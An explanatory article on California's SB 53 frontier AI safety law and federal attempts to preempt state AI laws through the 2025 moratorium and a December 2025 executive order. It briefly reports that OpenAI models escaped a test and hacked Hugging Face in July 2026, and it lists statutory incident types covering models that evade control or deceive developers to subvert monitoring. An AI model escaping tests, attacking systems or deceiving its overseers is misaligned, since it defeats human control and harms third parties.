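# California's fight against federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

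## What SB 53 requires and what preemption would do to it

Since May 2025, Congress and the Trump administration have tried three times to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. California, led by its Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, has resisted each time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the first attempt, a ban on enforcing state AI laws, from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, and members of Congress proposed a series of bills in 2026.

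California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is at the centre of the dispute. It places safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of those companies are in California, which is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits the act with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

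### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides a state rule that conflicts with it or that Congress says it overrides. Congress can choose how much state law to preempt. It can set a federal floor, which is a national minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which forbids states to require more.

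California requires AI companies to report a serious safety incident within 15 days. Suppose Congress set a 30-day deadline. If the federal law were a floor, California could keep its stricter rule, and a company that reported on day 25 would comply with federal law but violate state law. If it were a ceiling, the 15-day rule would be preempted and companies would have 30 days nationwide. Congress could also preempt state rules without replacing them, in which case companies would not have to report at all.

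The fifth section of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The section also makes the act's provisions severable, so a federal law that preempted only state incident-reporting rules would remove the 15-day reporting deadline and leave the rest of the act in force. SB 53 itself preempts any California city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

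### From the veto to the signing

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53 after his tougher bill, SB 1047, failed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly, test them for safety and undergo annual outside audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls an unusual move. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

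Newsom then turned to a group of experts led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former state Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025. According to the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the report made recommendations on grounding policy in evidence, weighing transparency against security risks and deciding how much to regulate a fast-moving field. The three leaders described their approach as "trust but verify".

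Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind that phrase. (Cuéllar is a co-author, so the account comes from inside the project.) A government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The proposed solution is to make companies produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, while public bodies get the means to check their claims.

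According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), SB 53 adopts key elements of the experts' report. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened the bill, including its safety and liability provisions. Another law firm's alert, Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

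### What the act requires

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about a frontier model when they release it.

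Nearly every duty refers back to "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
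- it commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it runs only in-house. The company sets its own standards on these topics. The act doesn't require a developer to withhold a model that fails a test unless the developer's own framework does. A company may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

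When a large developer makes a new frontier model available to third parties, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. For models that stay inside the company, it must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

Every frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

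- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

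The act exempts the reports from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of them.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act, they may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, and the employer may not retaliate. In court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal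 reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Breaches of the disclosure and reporting duties carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

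### How far the threshold reaches

The computing threshold quickly became outdated. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Whether those models fall outside the act depends on what computing is counted. The statute adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification, so a figure for the original run alone would be weak evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure does include reinforcement learning. If that is right, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models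 in the legal sense. This is still uncertain because the statute also counts the computing that went into an earlier model when a developer builds a new one on top of it, and a company that counted each release separately would get a lower total.

Anthropic is still covered by the act, because a single model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A commenter in the same thread guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. However, the requirements to publish a framework, publish a report on release day and report incidents within 15 days apply only to frontier models. For smaller models, the act only encourages companies to report incidents. Only the whistleblower chapter extends to smaller models, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of general-purpose models of any size, provided the employer is a frontier developer.

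Legislators foresaw part of this, warning in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They did not anticipate that models at the frontier would fall below the act's threshold. Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that size is a poor guide to danger, and the same objection now applies to SB 53, which he signed. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, but the legislature would have to enact any changes.

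SB 53's definition of an incident has also proved narrow. In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho writes. Under the statute, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only as deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

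### What Newsom said he would accept

When Newsom signed SB 53, he sent the state Senate a letter presenting the act as a blueprint for use beyond California "in the absence of" a comprehensive federal framework (Newsom, 2025, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*). He describes oversight of AI safety as joint work with Washington, above all on national security. If national standards "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he writes, California will need to take further action to align its rules with them, so that businesses do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asks the legislature to watch for such standards and to ensure alignment, "all while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

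His position therefore depends on the kind of law Congress passes. A federal floor would satisfy it, and under the letter's wording a single national rulebook at least as strict as California's might too, but a weaker ceiling would not. The letter does not address what California should do if Congress enacts a weaker ceiling, and under the act's terms the state's rules would then give way to federal law.

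Newsom points to a compliance pathway in the act as evidence of good faith. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares it intends to follow the designated federal rule then counts as complying with California's reporting standards, even if the federal rule does not require reports to the state. If the developer fails to follow the federal rule, it has violated state law. If the federal rule later weakens, the office must withdraw the designation.

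The pathway covers only incident reports. Aligning the safety frameworks, release-day reports and whistleblower rules with federal standards would take a new state law, which is presumably why the letter turns to the legislature. The pathway also lets a California agency judge whether the federal standard is good enough, whereas under preemption Congress would decide regardless of the agency's opinion. The agency could hardly call the 30-day deadline in the earlier example equivalent to 15 days.

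### How the companies responded

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork", as supporters of preemption usually call differing state AI rules, but that the technology would advance before Washington agreed on them. OpenAI had opposed the bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August 2025 it had urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. The final act gave OpenAI less, since the pathway requires equivalent standards and covers only incident reports. OpenAI still welcomed the act as a route to harmonisation with the federal government.

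Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI start-ups, was more hostile. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, granted that the act made some thoughtful allowances for start-ups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI and set a precedent for states to lead in governing a national market. The thresholds address part of the complaint about start-ups, since few of them train models on this scale, but not the worry about precedent, which New York and Illinois have since borne out.

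All three companies preferred federal rules but wanted different things from them. Anthropic was willing to accept a state law in the meantime, whereas Andreessen Horowitz saw state leadership itself as the problem. OpenAI has since changed its position. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that, after the Hugging Face hack, the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Newsom's administration published its own stricter proposals three months after that request.

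## The 2025 moratorium and the 99–1 Senate vote

The first federal attempt would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them with national rules. In May 2025, House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. SB 53 was not yet law; the California legislature sent it to Newsom that September, as Biometric Update reported, more than two months after the Senate voted the moratorium down.

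The moratorium would have blocked more than 20 California laws from the previous year and threatened 30 pending bills, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). One of the laws requires AI companies to give people tools for recognising AI-generated content. One of the bills would have made insurers report when they use AI to deny health care, and another would have made developers evaluate their systems before anyone used them to make decisions about jobs or housing.

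### The House text

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the moratorium, and the committee approved it 30–24 along party lines. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the clause as the House passed it. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. That definition would cover much ordinary software, such as a statistical model a landlord uses to screen tenants.

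The moratorium would have exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. It would also have exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to adopt, provided they placed no special burdens on it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's AI task force, said states would remain free to enforce consumer protection laws that do not target AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought a court might also exempt California's privacy law but warned the state not to count on it. The drafting supports Kak's caution because the clause joined its conditions with "and". If a court found that a general law regulated AI, the law would have been exempt only if it also had promoting AI as its main purpose.

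SB 53 would have fit neither exception, because it imposes documentation duties on AI developers alone and enforces those duties with civil fines. Newsom could still have signed it, but the Attorney General could not have sued anyone under it until 2035.

The House Rules Committee defeated an amendment by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. Few members had paid the AI clause much attention. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote in June that she would have voted no had she known it was there, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025).

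### From a ban to a funding condition

The Senate could not simply adopt the House text because Republicans were using reconciliation. This procedure lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Any senator may object to such a provision, the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is sound, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The House text was open to such an objection because merely ordering states to stop enforcing their laws neither raises nor spends federal money.

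Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of funding (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Under the text he released on June 5, a state that wanted money from BEAD, the $42 billion federal program for internet access, would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. A state could in theory forgo the money and keep enforcing its laws. Kak called this "really a strange bargain" for legislators whose rural districts depended on the grants.

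The parliamentarian let the provision stand. Cruz then narrowed it so that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the new wording still put the full $42 billion at risk. A state the size of California would have far less reason to give up its laws for a share of $500 million than for a share of $42 billion.

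### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Republicans held 53 seats, so they could lose few votes, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected to the moratorium since May. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate an artist's voice, and state laws on children's online safety. On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and listed several kinds of state law as exempt, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, voice and likeness.

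The exemptions covered only state laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that appeared the same evening, argued that this condition probably cancelled the exemptions. The ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The commentary also predicted heavy litigation, because any company facing enforcement could probably sue to block it.

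R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text, arguing that it only added named examples to a category of laws that Cruz's earlier draft already exempted. But the condition was new, and if it applied to the whole list, as Arnold and Bullock thought the punctuation implied, naming a law as an example would not have been enough to exempt it. A coalition of more than 130 groups made much the same objection, arguing that states had written many of these laws in response to AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design".

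Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, saying that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. the next day, July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment. Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium.

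### The case for a moratorium

A company that offers an AI product nationwide has to obey the laws of every state where it has customers. Each state that writes its own definitions, audits or disclosures adds legal and engineering work. Much of that work costs the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so Google can absorb it more easily than a start-up can. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued on this basis that differing state laws disproportionately harm small businesses. Obernolte said the patchwork would most hurt entrepreneurs who could not afford to follow several states' regimes. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation.

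Cruz also warned that a 50-state patchwork would drive AI development abroad and make America lose the race with China. Sean Heather of the Chamber said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

Another problem is that one state can end up governing the rest. Developers have little reason to build a separate model for California, so the strictest rule in a market that large tends to become the national rule, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. Cruz said SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had "a crippling effect on American AI", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. State Senator Josh Becker, a Silicon Valley Democrat who wrote the law on recognising AI content, saw the state's reach as an advantage, saying California was "big enough that we can influence the country on our own".

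In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lobbyists can most easily win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and few people understand it. He wrote that a pause would give regulators time to learn which risks are real. Ng conceded that a ten-year blanket ban was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested that a two-year ban covering only the worst proposals might have had a better chance.

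Supporters often measured the patchwork by the number of bills. Obernolte spoke of 1,000 pending in state legislatures, but most bills never become law. Tuquero reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and at least 75 measures adopted or enacted by June. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, called fears of a patchwork "overstated" because states copy from one another, as nearly 20 did after California passed its privacy act in 2018. This is a fair reply to the bill counts but a weaker one to concerns about small firms, since the agency's evidence was that the technology sector as a whole had prospered under those laws.

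### The reply from Congress's inaction

All of these arguments favour one national set of rules. *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations* (Hayek, 2025) quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the bill for "creating a single national standard for AI". But the House text created no such standard, leaving only existing federal law in place of the state laws it blocked.

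Blackburn centred her floor speech on this. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, and she listed failed bills on online privacy and AI imitations of artists. The states had acted instead. Her claim fits the 2024 record, when Congress passed four of more than 220 AI bills and state legislatures passed more than 130. The Privacy Protection Agency and a group of state attorneys general told Senate leaders that Congress very rarely overrides state law in a field with no federal law.

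Obernolte, who supported the moratorium, replied that nobody wanted it to last ten years and that Congress "needs to get its act together". He also blamed the states for some of the delay, arguing that state legislatures feel a "creative ownership" of their own frameworks and had resisted a federal privacy law the year before. He said Congress needed to act before the same thing happened with AI.

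The central disagreement is whether a pause would have made a federal law more likely. Obernolte's privacy example suggests that established state laws create opponents of a national one. But state laws are also the main reason companies ask Congress for national rules. Ten years without enforceable state laws would have removed much of that pressure, and the companies that lobbied hardest for preemption would have had the least need for a federal law to replace them.

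Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, welcomed the Senate's decision but added, "We can't have a patchwork of 50 different AI laws and regulations," according to San José Spotlight's *California lawmakers celebrate AI moratorium stripped from bill*. He wanted Congress to write the federal framework first.

### How California responded

On May 12, the day before the House committee took up the bill, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) objected to the moratorium in a letter to the committee's leaders. The agency argued that the moratorium would overrule the state's voters, who in 2020 had ordered it to write rules letting people opt out of automated decision-making. It asked Congress to "establish a baseline" and leave states free to adopt stronger laws.

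On May 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general in urging Congress to drop the measure. On June 23, he signed a second letter with the Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of five other states. By then Cruz had rewritten the ban as a funding condition, which the signatories opposed as firmly as outright preemption. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also led 35 state legislators, three of them Republicans, in a letter asking Congress to strike the provision, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

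Newsom issued his statement on June 17, when he released the expert report that shaped SB 53. He accused Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety" and promised that California would keep making policy (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). His office said the laws at risk were California's bans on AI-generated child pornography, deepfake pornography and robocall scams against the elderly.

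These were poor examples because the House had added its exception for criminal penalties before passing the bill. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the change was meant to address child sexual abuse material. California also criminalizes making AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, so that ban would probably have survived at least in part. The moratorium was a much greater threat to civil rules such as disclosure duties and privacy rights. These are harder to explain in a press release, but they made up most of what California's agencies and legislators were defending.

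After the vote, Becker said Congress had come "to its senses". He added that states must keep their flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard". Newsom attached nearly the same condition to SB 53 three months later.

### What the vote measured

The opposition was much weaker than the 99–1 margin suggests. Axios (2025) calculated that, with every Democrat in favour, Blackburn's side needed four Republicans to strike the provision. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed it from the start. So while she supported the compromise, the opponents were one vote short by the public count, and a tie would have left the provision in the bill. Cruz said the deal would have "passed easily" if she had stuck with it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy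 group Common Sense Media and opposed the measure, also thought it could still have survived as late as a few hours before the vote.

Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz no longer had the votes to keep the moratorium. He offered to accept her amendment to strike it by voice vote, which would have put no names on record, but she asked for a recorded vote. Republicans who had backed the moratorium could then join the majority, or vote to keep a provision that was going to fail and defend that vote to their constituents. Cruz voted to strike it. Despite the 99–1 result, the Senate was probably close to evenly divided on the moratorium.

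The moratorium would have preempted state laws without replacing them, and not everyone who opposed it opposed all preemption. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn said that Congress should not block the states "until" it passed preemptive laws on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell said that the result gave the Senate time to write a national framework.

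Cruz blamed the defeat on Newsom, China and a teachers' union leader. As Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he didn't mention the Republican state officials. They probably mattered more. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. Their opposition gave Republican senators a reason to break with the White House, which a Democratic governor could not have done.

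The advocacy groups opposing the moratorium extended well beyond California's usual allies. The Markup lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed the measure. Blackburn changed her mind after the groups attacked the "burden" clause. California's officials raised early objections and helped to organise other states, but the Democratic votes were never in doubt, and there is little sign that Newsom or Bonta changed any Republican's vote.

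After the defeat, Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. In September, as SB 53 was on its way to Newsom's desk, Cruz told a conference in Washington that the moratorium was "not at all dead".

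## Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate struck the moratorium, President Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same aim without Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of "minimally burdensome" national AI regulation and directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. An executive order binds federal agencies, not states, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

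### What the order directs

Trump gave federal agencies five main tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
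- Commerce also had 90 days to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money. Other agencies had to consider whether they could give discretionary grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them during the grant.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would begin only when Commerce published the list.
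- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law preempting state AI laws. Their recommendation became the White House framework of March 2026. One adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The agencies also had to consult him on most of the order's other tasks.

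The recommendation could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports, however, that the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

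SB 53 fits none of the exemptions. The order does not name it, but two of the tasks could easily affect it. Because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, Commerce could list it as compelling companies to speak, and an FCC disclosure standard would overlap with much of it.

### The federal case

In the order, Trump mainly argues that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that its companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". He has named China as the rival. ABC News reports that he considers state rules too great a risk for an industry that is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy.

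This argument is stronger against state laws that slow companies down more. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model could delay them by months. SB 53 requires no licence, and its largest burden is the staff time needed to write, publish and follow a safety framework. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, that is unlikely to decide a race with China. The argument is stronger against many such laws combined, particularly if other states add outside audits, as Illinois legislators did in a bill they passed in 2026.

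The order also repeats the patchwork argument, with emphasis on start-ups, most of which escape SB 53's heaviest duties.

Trump also made a new complaint, that some state laws forced companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. He argued that the law might force a company to make its model give false answers to avoid unequal results between protected groups. Sacks later wrote more bluntly that models should not have to alter truthful output "to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

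Whether this objection is right depends on what causes the unequal results. Adjusting a hiring model's scores to equalise outcomes makes them less accurate if the model accurately predicts who will do well in a job, but may make them more accurate if the model learned from the decisions of prejudiced managers. The objection does not apply to SB 53, which does not regulate what models tell users about any group of people.

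Trump's last complaint was that some states unlawfully regulate beyond their borders. California is the obvious target because its market is so large, but it is up to the courts to decide whether its reach is unlawful.

### Newsom's figures

Newsom replied the same day in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom). Trump and Sacks "aren't making policy", he said, "they're running a con". He accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, and argued that California had shown a state could regulate AI and still lead the industry.

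His office gave figures in support. California had 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the Bay Area received 51 per cent of the American AI start-up funding recorded by Carta, a platform for managing company shares, while New York State received 11 per cent. California also had 15.7 per cent of the country's AI job postings in 2024, almost twice the share of Texas, which came second.

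The dated figures all come from before Newsom signed SB 53, so these numbers do not show that the law is harmless. They are better evidence about California's earlier laws. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), and those laws plainly did not drive the industry away. But companies also go to the Bay Area for its investors, universities and engineers, and the figures cannot show how much faster the industry might have grown under lighter rules.

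A more basic problem with using location as evidence is that California's AI laws generally apply to companies that serve Californians, wherever those companies are based. A developer therefore gains little by being based in Texas instead of San Francisco. If the laws slowed every American developer equally, California's share of companies and funding would stay the same. The figures are evidence against the claim that regulation drives companies out of California, but not against Trump's claim that it holds back the whole country.

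### Whether to sue

Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, promised to fight the order in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have to bring the state's case, thought a lawsuit had to wait until the federal government acted. Federal courts hear disputes over actual or imminent injuries, and on the day Trump signed the order, it had not cost California money or blocked any of its laws.

A state can sometimes sue before it loses money. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for San Francisco and Santa Clara County in a suit over Trump's first-term order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The government had not yet withheld the money, but the court heard the case because the threat was specific enough. The December order was vaguer because Commerce still had to choose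 which laws to list, so California could not yet show that SB 53 would be among them. Bonta's caution was probably sound. No California lawsuit against the order had come to light by early December 2026.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted AI laws for his own state, agreed with California that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, although Congress could. Presidential orders are not among the kinds of federal law that the Constitution makes supreme over state law, so the December order could affect SB 53 only if an agency used a power that Congress had given it or a court struck down the act.

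### The list, the FCC and the FTC

The Commerce list was supposed to identify the targets for the rest of the plan, but it is unclear whether Commerce ever published it. In April 2026, more than a month after the deadline, Axios described it only as something the department had been due to produce. If there is no list, Commerce has no basis for declaring California ineligible for broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period has not begun.

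An FCC standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53. A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law only in areas where Congress has given the agency authority. Congress created the FCC to regulate communication by wire and radio, and no statute clearly extends its authority to how companies develop AI models. California won a similar argument in 2022, when the Ninth Circuit let it enforce its net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The court reasoned that the FCC could not preempt state rules in an area it lacked authority to regulate.

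If the FCC did adopt a valid, strict standard, California could accept it for incident reports through SB 53's compliance pathway. A valid but weak standard would lead to a court fight over whether the FCC could preempt the state's rules.

The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. It reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts its model's answers to serve an ideological aim, so a state law that required such distortion would conflict with the federal ban on deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) again uses Colorado as the example and describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that Colorado has since revised its law.

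The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that judging which AI outputs are accurate enough would make the government an arbiter of speech. Public comments closed on July 31, and it is unclear whether the FTC has adopted a final version.

Even a final FTC policy statement would have little effect on SB 53, because it would only explain how the agency reads the law and would not bind the courts. The FTC's theory also covers only laws that make companies change a model's answers. SB 53 instead makes companies publish their safety practices and report incidents, which if anything gives customers more accurate information.

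### The broadband money

The order threatens only BEAD "non-deployment funds", the money left over once a state has paid for building networks. For California, that is much less than the roughly $1.8 billion usually cited as the amount at risk, which is the state's entire BEAD allocation. The CPUC (2026), the state commission that runs the program in California, puts the allocation at about $1.86 billion.

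When Trump signed the order, California was proposing to spend $1.58 billion on construction, which left about $280 million at risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, later approved only $1.42 billion in construction awards, according to Fierce Network (2026). That raised the remainder to about $440 million, less than a quarter of the headline figure. The order's separate instruction on discretionary grants could put more money at risk, but it only told agencies to study the idea.

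The Supreme Court limited conditions like these in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, the condition must relate to the program's purpose, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion. The executive branch cannot add conditions on its own authority, which is why Trump lost the sanctuary case in 2018.

California's best argument would be that Congress never authorised this condition. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not make a state's broadband money depend on its AI laws. The connection between broadband funding and AI laws is also weak. The order directs Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, presumably to help the condition survive in court. But it is hard to see how safety reports from a few AI developers would slow down cable installation in rural California.

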